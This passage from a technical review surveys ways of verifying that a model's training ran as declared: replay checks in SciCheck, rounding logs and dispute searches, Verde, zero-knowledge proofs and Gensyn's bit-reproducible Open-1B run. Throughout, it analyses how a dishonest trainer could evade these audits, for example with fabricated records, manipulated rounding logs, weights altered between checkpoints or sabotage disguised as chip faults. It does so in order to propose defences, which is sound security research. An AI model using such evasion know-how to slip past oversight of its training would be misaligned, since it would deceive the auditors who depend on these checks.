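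$$\eta_{\text{flipped}} \approx (1-2s)^2\,\eta$$

Flipping the signs of 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the signal, flipping 30% leaves 16%, and flipping half leaves essentially nothing. With a cut-off at 40% of the verifier's signal, the check should start to catch attacks when the flipped fraction $s$ satisfies $(1-2s)^2 = 0.4$, which is at about 18%. In practice the threshold was between 14% and 18%, because honest scientists' signals were slightly lower than the verifier's. The check caught every run with 30% or 50% of signs flipped. At 10%, it caught 29% of the runs on the CNN and none on the MLP or autoencoder, but the replays caught the runs it missed.

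A stricter cut-off would catch weaker attacks but also reject more honest runs. The researchers tuned the judge to perform as well as possible while rejecting fewer than 5% of honest runs. With a new random seed, it rejected between 5.2% and 9.6% of them, mostly because one verifier's reference run for each type of network was unusual. With that seed, its F1 without replay was only 0.433 to 0.609.

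No cut-off helps detect fabricated records. The forger in these experiments filled the gap with slightly altered copies of statistics from the genuine part of the run, so a detector that uses only the statistics receives numbers that came almost unchanged from honest training. The researchers tried three kinds of anomaly detector and measured how often a randomly chosen fabricated run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The best detector scored 56%, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, the judge's neural network scored 98% for mislabelled MLP runs and 100% for the autoencoder's corrupted images.

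Better detectors might notice this particular forgery, but nothing in SciCheck ties the snapshots the scientist reports to the computation. A dishonest scientist could therefore submit the statistics of a separate honest run. Nguyen and colleagues propose recomputing the statistics during each replayed segment and comparing them with the submitted ones, but have not tested this.

### How many segments to replay

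If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated, one random draw has a probability of $1-s$ of landing on a genuine segment. The run passes only if all $k$ draws do (here $k$ is the number of segments drawn, not the interval between checkpoints), so

$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le (1-s)^k$$

With ten draws, at most 35% of runs with 10% fabricated should pass, and at most 3% of runs with 30% fabricated. To catch 10% fabrication with 95% probability, the verifier needs

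$$0.9^k \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

so 29 segments are enough. For these small networks, that takes between one and four seconds of replay.

The measured pass rates mostly agreed with the formula. The largest gap was on the CNN, where 22 of 45 runs that were 10% fabricated passed the replay check. In 21 of them, the draws missed every fabricated segment. In the other, one draw landed on the segment where genuine training stopped, after 35 of its 50 steps. That segment passed because its error ratio of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The formula assumes that any fabricated segment fails once drawn, but a partly fabricated segment can pass under a loose tolerance.

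The formula also requires the scientist to commit the whole run before seeing any of the draws. SciCheck saves storage by drawing after each pass through the data, but after the tenth draw the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability would remove this problem, because the scientist would never know which draw was the last.

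Random replay works much less well against sabotage that affects only one segment, such as a brief intervention to plant a backdoor. A verifier that replays ten of the CNN's 83 segments at random has a 12% chance of including a particular one. The MLP's longer run had about eight times as many segments, so the chance was 1.5%. To include a given segment with 95% probability, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run. Even if the verifier replayed the sabotaged segment, the change might be small enough to stay within the tolerance.

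### Why the CNN's tolerance varied

In SciCheck, each verifier replays segments of their own reference run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error ratio, with a minimum of 0.0001. A margin is needed because an honest segment can exceed the largest error the verifier observed. If a verifier replayed 90 segments and set the tolerance at the largest error, a scientist's ten honest segments would have a 10% chance of including one that exceeds it. This follows from the reasoning behind the rank test, assuming honest errors all follow the same distribution.

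For the CNN, the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The GPU's convolution operations do not always give the same bits, so even honest replays differ, and some reference runs contained much larger differences than others. Each tolerance was ten times the largest honest error, so that error was about 0.005 for one verifier and 0.084 for another.

With a tolerance of 0.84, the committed end weights could be wrong by 84% of the distance the replay covered and still pass. The tighter tolerances leave less room for tampering but can reject honest work. About 3% of honest CNN runs failed the replay check, including three runs of the 300,000-parameter version. When the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with new reference runs, no honest run failed, so those three rejections seem to have depended on which reference run the verifier had.

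Measuring errors across several reference runs should make the tolerance steadier. The verifier should also replay those runs on every type of GPU the blueprint allows, as Su and colleagues did.

### Cost and untested attacks

Checking one submission took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. The verifier's reference run took up most of that time, while replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that if retraining produced different weights, the verifier still would not know whether to accept the original model. Committing one pass at a time reduced checkpoint storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would need.

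For a large language model, even one reference run would usually take too much computation. But since replay accounted for nearly all the detection in these experiments, a verifier with access to the checkpoints might do without the judge and measure honest errors on a much shorter run. Su and colleagues needed only 100 early steps to set their gradient limits. They estimated that having five verifiers each replay 5% of a run that fine-tunes one part of Qwen3-4B would add 14.3% to the computation, not counting the computation needed to set the limits.

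Nobody has tested SciCheck against adaptive adversaries, who know how the check works and design their records to pass it, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence for it. The experiments included only one method of fabrication, which was not designed to survive replay. The published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well SciCheck would detect the kind of forger who defeated Proof-of-Learning.

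The researchers also have not yet built the ledger, and the protocol does not require each committed segment to start from the weights with which the previous one ended. A scientist could therefore commit segments from an honest run and submit a model from another. To prevent this, the verifier would have to check that the segments connect and that the last one ends with the submitted model. It could do this by comparing hashes, without any further replay.

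## Finding the first step at which two runs disagree: optimistic verifiable training

Any tolerance for differences between runs leaves some room for tampering. The alternative is to make honest runs agree exactly, even on different types of GPU, so that a single differing bit shows that something changed. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this for two small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their method also finds where two runs first differ, which narrows a dispute about a whole run to a few steps.

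### Client, trainer and auditor

A client, such as a small company, pays a trainer to train a model. If the client later becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor, such as a non-profit organisation or a rival training service, to repeat the run. If the two results differ, a judge decides who is right, but the judge can repeat only a small part of the run. The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the trainer's work unless somebody challenges it.

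The auditor may well use a different type of GPU from the trainer. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results whenever they repeated a run on one type of GPU, but different weights on different types, even with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. An honest trainer would therefore fail every audit run on a different type of GPU. Looking for the first difference wouldn't help, because rounding makes the runs diverge within the first few steps, whether or not someone tampered with a later one. The hardware differences have to be removed before a mismatch can count as evidence of tampering.

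### Rounding the differences away

When two GPUs add the same numbers in different orders, their results usually differ only in the last few digits. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train in FP64, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant decimal digits, and round the output of every layer to FP32, which has about seven, in both the forward and backward passes. Most of the time, both GPUs' results round to the same FP32 number.

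Occasionally the two results fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. The paper gives an example with smaller formats, in which the computer adds three numbers in FP32 and rounds the sum to FP16:

$$(10.02 + 13.162813) + 0.2 = 23.3828144 \;\rightarrow\; 23.390625$$

$$(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.162813 = 23.3828125 \;\rightarrow\; 23.375$$

FP16 has no numbers between 23.375 and 23.390625, and the midpoint is 23.3828125. The upper sum is just above the midpoint and rounds up, while the lower sum is exactly on it and rounds down under the tie-breaking rule. Rounding has made the difference between the sums about 8,000 times larger.

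To prevent this, the trainer keeps a rounding log. Suppose the trainer's GPU produces the upper sum and the auditor's GPU produces the lower one. The trainer logs "up", so the auditor also rounds up to 23.390625 instead of rounding down.

But the auditor must not always copy the trainer's rounding direction. Suppose the trainer gets 23.375002 and the auditor gets 23.374998. Both round to 23.375, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would end up at 23.359375, the next FP16 number below. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if the value is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore".

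Random numbers needed separate treatment because, with the same seed, PyTorch's generator gave different numbers on different GPU types when a program requested more than 40,960 at once. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by requesting fewer numbers at a time.

### Searching for the disputed step

During the run, the trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals. As in SciCheck, the trainer combines the hashes in pairs into a Merkle tree. The tree's single top hash, called the root, changes if the weights at any checkpoint change.

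The auditor repeats the run, following the rounding log, and builds a second tree. If the roots match, every hashed checkpoint matches. If they don't, the auditor compares the two hashes just below each root, which cover the first and second halves of the run. If the hashes for the first half differ, the runs first disagree there. Otherwise, the disagreement begins in the second half. The auditor repeats the comparison within whichever half contains the first disagreement, until a single checkpoint remains.

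Each comparison halves the part of the run that remains in question, so a run of one million steps with a hash after every step needs about 20 comparisons:

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

The million hashes take up only 32 MB. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed fails the audit.

The search ends with two neighbouring checkpoints, and the parties agree on the earlier one but disagree on the later one. The judge can then repeat only the training between them to see whose result is correct, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run.

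Finding the first step at which two runs disagree narrows an investigator's search to one batch of data, the machines that processed it and the software they were running. It doesn't identify the cause, because a poisoned example, a faulty chip or a driver update could each produce a first disagreement at the same step. The cause may also lie slightly earlier, because Srivastava and colleagues hash only the weights. If somebody alters the optimizer's running averages, the weights stay the same until the next update.

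The search also finds only the first disagreement. After that the runs have different weights, so all later checkpoints will normally differ too, whether or not anyone interfered again. To look for a second incident, the auditor has to resume training from the trainer's checkpoint just after the disputed step.

### Tests and costs

Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti). They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch on small photographs and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights in every case when the auditor used the rounding log, but their runs still diverged when the auditor rounded without it.

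| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Values the auditor had to correct per step | about 25 | about 21 |

If the baseline already used FP64, the slowdown compared with ordinary FP32 training is larger than these times suggest.

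The main drawback is the storage the log requires. Training ResNet-50 for the full 100 passes through the data takes about 78,000 steps, so the log would fill about 7.5 TB. For GPT-2, the log takes about 39 KB per token of training text, so training even this small model on 100 billion tokens would produce a log of nearly 4 petabytes.

The paper compares this with Proof-of-Learning, which would store 2.78 GB per step for GPT-2, 140 times as much, if the trainer saved the weights at every step. The advantage is much smaller for ResNet-50, whose weights take only 92 MB in FP32, about as much as its log for one step.

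For ResNet-50, the auditor needs only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries the trainer logs per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. Coarser rounding might make the log unnecessary. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only 27 of the 32 bits, the auditor needed no corrections, although another model or GPU might still need some.

Badash and colleagues, including Srivastava and Boneh, later cited how much storage the log needs as a reason for developing Hawkeye, which emulates the GPU instead. They also wrote that earlier verification methods can degrade a model's quality, but did not say that rounding logs do. The 2024 tests give little support for that second objection, since rounding to as few as 26 bits did not change ResNet-50's accuracy and had little effect on the test loss.

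Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Verde*. Optimistic verifiable training assumes that differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits of the higher-precision format, but nothing guarantees this. If a larger difference occurred, an honest trainer would fail the audit.

### Can a trainer misuse the rounding log?

The auditor follows instructions written by the trainer being audited, which is an obvious weakness. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer can find the $n$ values close enough to a boundary for either direction to pass, then choose their preferred model from the $2^n$ possible ones.

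They answer that all these models come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor this way. In their measurements, models trained on different GPUs differed by an average weight distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. A client who would accept any data order should therefore have little to fear. They leave a full analysis of deliberate manipulation to future work.

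This is reasonable for the models they tested, but less so for pretraining a language model. In the reruns by Chang and colleagues, rounding alone moved the weights almost as far as changing the seed did. A trainer could run several versions with different rounding and submit the one that refuses the fewest harmful requests. Trying several seeds would work about as well, so the client would have to control both the seed and the rounding.

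Another gap in the published correction rule is that the auditor checks which side of the rounded number their own result lies on, but not whether the result is near the midpoint. A trainer who logged false directions could therefore shift many values by one unit in the last place, including values on which the two GPUs agree. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting any logged direction that would change a value far from the midpoint. They should also count the corrections, since thousands per step would be suspicious when honest runs need about 25.

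### Verde: from a step to a single operation

Even one training step of a large model may be too much work for the judge. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, which is building a marketplace for computing power, extend the search to within a single step. In their system, Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If the results differ, a referee identifies the wrong ones, and the client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest.

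The search for the disputed step uses fewer rounds than a binary search. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the trainers don't do it after every step. They save perhaps 100 checkpoints during the run, and the referee compares all 100 hashes at once to find the first that differs. The trainers then rerun only the stretch between that checkpoint and the last matching one, saving 100 more closely spaced checkpoints, and the referee compares again. For a million steps, three rounds are enough, because the stretch shrinks from 10,000 steps to 100 and then to one. Each trainer repeats about 1% of the run but has to store several terabytes of checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints per round, each would store a few hundred gigabytes and repeat just over 5%.

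Next, the trainers break the disputed step into its operations, such as matrix multiplications, and list them in a fixed order covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer. For each one, they record the operation, where its inputs came from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from these records, so a trainer can't change them after seeing where the dispute is. The referee then finds the first record that differs. The type of difference determines how the referee resolves the dispute, and it also helps an investigator narrow down the cause.

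| What differs in the first mismatched record | How the referee decides | What an investigator might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Checks both versions against the model the client specified | Altered code or settings |
| The input | Checks it against the agreed checkpoint, the declared data or an earlier output that both trainers accept | Altered data or a false record |
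| The output, although the operation and input match | Recomputes that one operation | A chip fault, an altered kernel or an undeclared change of software |

The referee has to compute only when the outputs differ, and recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Verde works only if honest trainers get the same bits on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues replaced the rounding log with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. The client has to pay for the job at least twice, and if all the trainers use the same doctored library, no dispute arises.

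This kind of search can also use tolerances. TAO, by Yao and colleagues, splits a model's computation into parts, then keeps splitting the part whose results differ by more than the limits measured for its operations. When it reaches a single operation, it checks the result against the worst-case rounding error. If that limit is too loose to decide the case, a committee votes using the measured limits.

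### Replacing the auditor's replay with a proof

All these methods require somebody to repeat the training and see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both. It is a short piece of data that lets a trainer convince anyone that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing the private inputs. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, but producing it takes far more.

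Researchers have built such systems for parts of training. Several cover LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a system that combines the proofs for a whole run into one file of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second.

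Training all of a model's weights is much harder to prove. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proving time of 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters, compared with 6 seconds for their own method.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model. Their system, *zkLLMPoT*, instead proves how well a finished model scores on data that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. They measured 131 seconds of proving time for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof can support a claim about the model's behaviour on the chosen data, but it gives no evidence about how the model was trained.

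Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they propose a system for pretraining models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They point out that existing systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs don't cover the rounded floating-point calculation the GPU performed. Their design would check that calculation bit for bit.

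Before training, the trainer would publish a hash that commits to the data, the initial weights and a private description of the training step. During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A separate device on the network would hash the messages between machines, so that the trainer could not fabricate a run. The auditor would later pick a step and some random values from it. The trainer would repeat that step and prove that the chosen values follow from the committed ones, so the auditor would not have to repeat it.

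For each set of values, the auditor would check 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be

$$(1-0.01)^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

The check is much weaker against small changes. If only one entry in 100,000 were wrong, the check would miss it about 95% of the time. It also covers only the steps the auditor picks.

Most of this remains a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making training deterministic added 1.6% to 8.2% to the time per step for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs, depending on the length of the texts. They also measured early versions of the hashing. The proving times are estimates, such as about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs for a complete proof of one step of a 405-billion-parameter model. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest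 is proving the backward pass of a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters.

Another open problem is telling silent data corruption from tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume one corruption event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a far higher rate than that of the interruptions Meta recorded. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such events. An honest trainer could not produce a valid proof for a corrupted value, and a saboteur could try to pass off a deliberate change as a chip error.

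## A training run built to be repeated bit for bit: Open-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that it pretrained entirely with RepOps, the library behind Verde. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs in six nodes of eight. Donaghy and colleagues, all at Gensyn, wanted anyone to be able to replay any training step on a single ordinary device and get exactly the same bits, without a tolerance or a rounding log. The replay software supports NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, and x86 and ARM CPUs.

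### Getting different chips to agree

RepOps adds the terms of every sum in the same order on every processor. Gensyn explains in documentation from earlier in 2026 that every kernel divides its sums into blocks of the same size on all GPU designs. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, because different chips approximate these functions differently.

RepOps makes every chip round twice when computing $a \times b + c$, although the earlier documentation specifies the fused multiply-add instead. Either convention would work as long as the trainer and all the auditors use the same one.

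Subnormal numbers, the values closest to zero, cause another mismatch. The optimizer keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring a gradient of $10^{-20}$ gives $10^{-40}$, which is subnormal in FP32. By default, an NVIDIA GPU keeps this number, while an Apple GPU replaces it with zero. RepOps makes all processors replace subnormals with zero because Apple GPUs don't reliably keep them.

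Even taking an average can give different bits. To divide by a whole number, a CPU does an ordinary division, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which it has already rounded. With four decimal digits, for example:

$$2 \div 3 = 0.6667 \qquad\qquad 2 \times 0.3333 = 0.6666$$

Dividing by a number and multiplying by its reciprocal always give the same result when the number is a power of two. During most of Open-1B's training, each step averaged over six batches per GPU, eight GPUs per node and six nodes, so the two averages over six could have differed between the methods. Gensyn multiplies by the reciprocal everywhere.

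Most of the model's large matrix multiplications use INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format, which Gensyn chose for speed. INT8 also makes results easier to reproduce, because whole numbers add up exactly in any order as long as the total stays in range. RepOps uses a similar approach in the backward pass of attention, where atomic adds usually make results vary. It sums the query gradients in 64-bit fixed point, which represents each value as a whole multiple of a tiny unit.

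The counter-based random-number generator, which computes each value directly from the seed and a position, matters mainly for the initial weights. Open-1B doesn't use dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the only other randomness is in the order of the data.

### One data order for any cluster

Gensyn defines the training data as a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Three random choices, all derived from the run's seed, determine the sequence: which of four sources supplies the next document, the order of each source's files, and the order of the documents within each file. The program joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens.

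It divides the windows among the GPUs only after that. With 48 GPUs, GPU number 5 takes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. With 24 GPUs, each would take twice as many, but the step as a whole would use the same windows. Each checkpoint records the position in the sequence, so a resumed run or an auditor can continue from the same place.

Small details can break such a scheme. The order of the files depends partly on a hash of the source's name, and Python's built-in hash for text can change each time a program starts. Gensyn instead uses SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that always produces the same output for the same name.

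### Adding gradients in a fixed order

For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows, split into 288 micro-batches of four. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six micro-batches and added up their gradients. The cluster then combined the totals from all the GPUs.

NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for communication between GPUs, adds gradients in an order that depends on how the GPUs are connected. When Gensyn added one node's gradients on a single device, the result matched NCCL's to about one part in $10^{11}$ but was not bit-identical. Gensyn therefore separated communication from addition. Within a node, each GPU receives its share of the other GPUs' gradients unchanged, then adds them in order of GPU number.

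The six nodes combine their totals in pairs:

$$\big((g_0+g_1)+(g_2+g_3)\big)+(g_4+g_5)$$

Here $g_0$ to $g_5$ are the averaged gradients of the six nodes. Any replay has to use the same grouping, even if it runs on one laptop.

### Replaying one step

To replay a step, the auditor's device acts as each of the 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the complete state before the step and finds the right place in the data.
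2. It runs the first GPU's six micro-batches one after another, multiplying each gradient by 1/6 and adding it to a running total.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that node, adding each GPU's total to the node's total in order. It then multiplies the node's total by 1/8, which gives $g_0$.
4. It repeats this for the other five nodes, combining nodes as soon as a pair is complete. Once it has $g_1$, for example, it adds it to $g_0$ and keeps only the sum.
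5. It multiplies the final sum by 1/6, lets the optimizer update the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

Combining pairs early saves memory. With eight nodes, this method never holds more than four complete gradients at once, while waiting for all eight to arrive would mean holding eight. The program can also move waiting totals to disk, so only the two it is adding have to be in memory.

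An auditor can replay the run on a single device, but needs to know how many GPUs and nodes the original cluster had and how they were arranged. If Gensyn had used 24 GPUs, the data would have been the same, but the gradients would have been grouped differently and the results would generally not have been bit-identical.

### Dividing the audit among volunteers

Gensyn has published the final weights, the full pretraining dataset, the training and evaluation code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step and the replay software. The run took 80,957 steps, so there are about 810 checkpoints. Each takes up about 16 GB for the weights and the optimizer's two running averages, so the full set takes up about 13 TB.

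At the speed Gensyn measured on one node, a single H100 would take about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, or about 15 minutes per step, not counting hashing. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to certify individual steps until the whole run is covered, and they compare this to open-source software, where different people check different functions.

Checking a particular step can take much longer than 15 minutes, because most steps do not start at a checkpoint. To check step 150, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 100 and replay the 49 steps in between. Auditing whole stretches of 100 steps makes more sense, and each stretch would take one H100 about a day. About 810 volunteers with one H100 each could cover the run in about a day, but they would have to coordinate, because if each chose a stretch at random, about 37% would remain unchecked.

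They would also have to trust each other's reports. The correct hashes are public, so a lazy auditor could copy one and claim to have replayed the step. The Open-1B paper describes no safeguard against this. To prevent it, each auditor could publish a second hash, computed from the full replayed state and the auditor's name. Someone who had only the original hash could not compute the second one, but another auditor who replayed the step could check it.

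There is little published evidence of actual auditing. The run consists of seven segments because Gensyn had to restart training. After each restart, Gensyn repeated some steps and compared their hashes with those from the previous segment. This tested whether the run could resume correctly on the company's own cluster, but it was not an independent audit and did not test other types of hardware. Donaghy and colleagues give no count of steps audited by outsiders, and no such count appears to have been published by early December 2026.

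### What it cost

Reproducibility across hardware made training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues compared their system with ordinary PyTorch, using the same model design, data and batch size. The table gives speeds in thousands of tokens per second.

| Nodes (8 H100s each) | Ordinary PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, INT8 | RepOps, INT8, hashing every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 40.0 |
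| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 132.7 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 169.4 |

Without hashing, the INT8 version that Gensyn used was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed mainly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the slow network between nodes. On six nodes, RepOps used about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical computing power, while PyTorch used 26.6%.

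These figures understate the slowdown from reproducibility itself, because INT8 is faster than BF16. With BF16 on both sides of the comparison, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one node and 8.8 times slower on six.

Hashing added about 6 seconds to each step, or 21.4% of the step time on six nodes. Gensyn's program copies the data from the GPUs to the CPU before hashing it, and the company expects to remove nearly all of this extra time by hashing on the GPUs. With hashing included, the run took 27.8 days of active training, 6.7 times as long as the roughly four days PyTorch would have taken on the same six nodes.

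The overhead depends heavily on the comparison. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues reported that RepOps added only about 60% to the running time of a Llama model of similar size on an A100. The GPUs and the software differed, so the two results don't show that RepOps has become slower. A library that fixes the order of addition has a larger relative overhead when the ordinary version is highly optimised, as Gensyn's PyTorch baseline was.

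Determinism on a single type of hardware adds far less overhead, at most 8.2% in tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. A company that audits its own training on its own GPUs may therefore have little reason to use RepOps, but without it, outsiders with other hardware could not check the results bit for bit.

Slower training also meant a weaker model. In Donaghy and colleagues' comparison, Open-1B scored 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as many tokens (4 trillion), scored 61.5. The difference in data probably explains much of the gap, but INT8 seems to have hurt too. When Gensyn trained the same design on the same data with ordinary PyTorch in BF16, the two models' training losses ended about 0.2 nats apart.

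If BF16 had the lower loss, as one would expect, this is a substantial penalty. Donaghy and colleagues' fit to Open-1B's held-out loss implies that the model would need about five times as much data to improve by 0.2 nats. Running RepOps in BF16 would have taken only about 1.7 times as long. BF16 might therefore have been the better choice, assuming that the reproducible BF16 kernels train as well as PyTorch's.

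### Can a single hash prove how the model was trained?

Donaghy and colleagues write that the run ends in a single hash, which "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". A hash alone can't prove this, because a dishonest trainer can hash a false state as easily as a true one. It only commits the trainer to a claim, which people would have to verify by replaying the steps.

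Let $s_t$ be the complete state after step $t$, $d_t$ the declared data for that step, $F$ the declared training step and $h_t$ the published hash. Leaving aside the fact that Gensyn also hashes the data and gradients, an auditor has to check two things:

$$H(s_{t-1}) = h_{t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H\big(F(s_{t-1}, d_t)\big) = h_t$$

The first check shows that the step started where the previous one ended, and the second shows that the step was correct. The declared recipe produces the model if both checks pass for all 80,957 steps, the initial weights come from the declared seed, and the last state contains the released weights.

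Without the first check, a trainer could alter the weights between two steps. If someone modifies the checkpoint at step 50,000 and training continues from the modified version, an auditor who starts there will find that all the following steps match. Only someone who replays the stretch from step 49,900 and compares its end with the published checkpoint will find the change. Hundreds of successful audits of the other 809 stretches won't reveal it. Donaghy and colleagues do not explain how the hashes of individual steps combine into the single hash, so outsiders can't tell from the paper whether that hash covers these links.

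Replaying the run also requires the exact training recipe. According to the paper, the trainer skips five optimizer steps whenever the gradient's size before clipping (scaling down large gradients) exceeds 5, which happened only twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. But the paper's statistics also include a gradient of size 7.06 at step 247 with no skip, presumably because the rule was switched off during warm-up. A replay program written from the paper's description would therefore produce a mismatch at step 247, unlike Gensyn's code. A successful audit confirms that Gensyn ran its published code, which may differ from the paper in details like this.

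The paper's introduction lists RepOps among the things Gensyn provides, but the conclusion calls it proprietary. According to Gensyn's developer documentation, its related product for running models combines open-source scripts with proprietary components, which users download under a licence. If auditors can't read and rebuild the kernels, they have to trust that the kernels compute what they should, because replays that all use the same doctored library would still match.

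An error during Open-1B's development shows how this could happen by accident. An early INT8 version of the attention kernel returned zero for every query gradient. Gensyn noticed that the overall gradient was slowly growing, traced the problem and fixed it. Comparing hashes could not have revealed the error, because every auditor would have computed the same zeros.

Auditors could test RepOps without its source code by comparing each operation with a high-precision calculation. This would catch gross errors like the zeros, but not code that gives wrong results only on particular inputs. A second, independently written library that produced the same bits would be much better evidence. *RepDL* (2025) describes an open-source library that aims for identical training results across CPUs and GPUs by using correct rounding and a fixed order of addition. This library could not replace RepOps in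 an audit of Open-1B as it stands, because it would have to follow all of RepOps' conventions to produce the published hashes. But it suggests that a library for bit-identical training need not be proprietary.

Auditors also need the right version of the library. Gensyn warns that release 0.6.0 of its product for running models changed the exact output of one kernel, so some results recorded with 0.5.0 may no longer match. A similar update to the training kernels could make honest replays of Open-1B fail. Gensyn and its auditors should therefore record the library's hash along with the result.

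Gensyn has a commercial interest in people trusting these kernels. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network with its own cryptocurrency, where reproducible AI models settle bets on prediction markets. This interest is another reason to want independent audits and a second implementation, though it doesn't make the technical results wrong.

Even a complete audit with trustworthy kernels would not show that the model is safe, because the checks would not detect harmful documents in the declared dataset. Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering that other groups had applied to its four public sources.

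### What a mismatch would mean

For an ordinary open model, a mismatch between a rerun and the published run is only weak evidence of tampering. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with 1-bit weights, comes with public code, scripts and logs, and all its experiments use fixed seeds. Repeating one of its configurations still changed the loss by up to about 0.02 nats in stable runs, because of GPU rounding. An outsider whose loss differed from the published value by 0.01 nats would therefore have no reason to suspect tampering.

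If RepOps works as intended, ordinary rounding differences could not explain even one wrong bit in a step of Open-1B's training, so the mismatch would need another explanation. Replacing one row of text in one batch, as Speck and Shepard did, should change the published hash at that step, even if the final model behaved the same. An investigator would then know which step to examine, instead of having to compare two finished models.

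Repeating the step on several types of hardware would narrow down the cause:

| Result of the replays | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| They agree with each other but not with the published hash | A fault, an undeclared change or tampering in the original run, or all the auditors have the wrong code or library version |
| One differs from the others, which match the published hash | A faulty machine or a wrong setup at one auditor |
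| They differ according to the type of processor | An error in RepOps on one type of processor |

The first result would be the most serious, but it would not prove tampering. Gensyn's run used about 32,000 GPU-hours. An honest run of this size would contain between 0.3 and 3 silent data corruption errors on average at the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, but only about 0.01 at the rate of corruption-related interruptions that Meta recorded. Nobody knows which rate is closer for Gensyn's cluster, so one mismatched step might well be a chip fault, but a dozen spread over different machines would be much harder to explain that way.

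A mismatch would also interrupt the audit. Suppose a chip made an error at step 101 and training continued from the corrupted state. An auditor who replays the run from the checkpoint at step 100 gets the correct result for step 101, which is not the state Gensyn used for step 102. The hash doesn't reveal that state, so nobody can check steps 102 to 200 until Gensyn supplies it. A saboteur could exploit this by making a change at step 101, blaming a chip error, and then making further changes unchecked until the next checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps would shorten the uncheckable stretch from 99 steps to 9, but would increase storage from about 13 TB to 130 TB.

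## Replaying a sample of the steps: ReplayAudit

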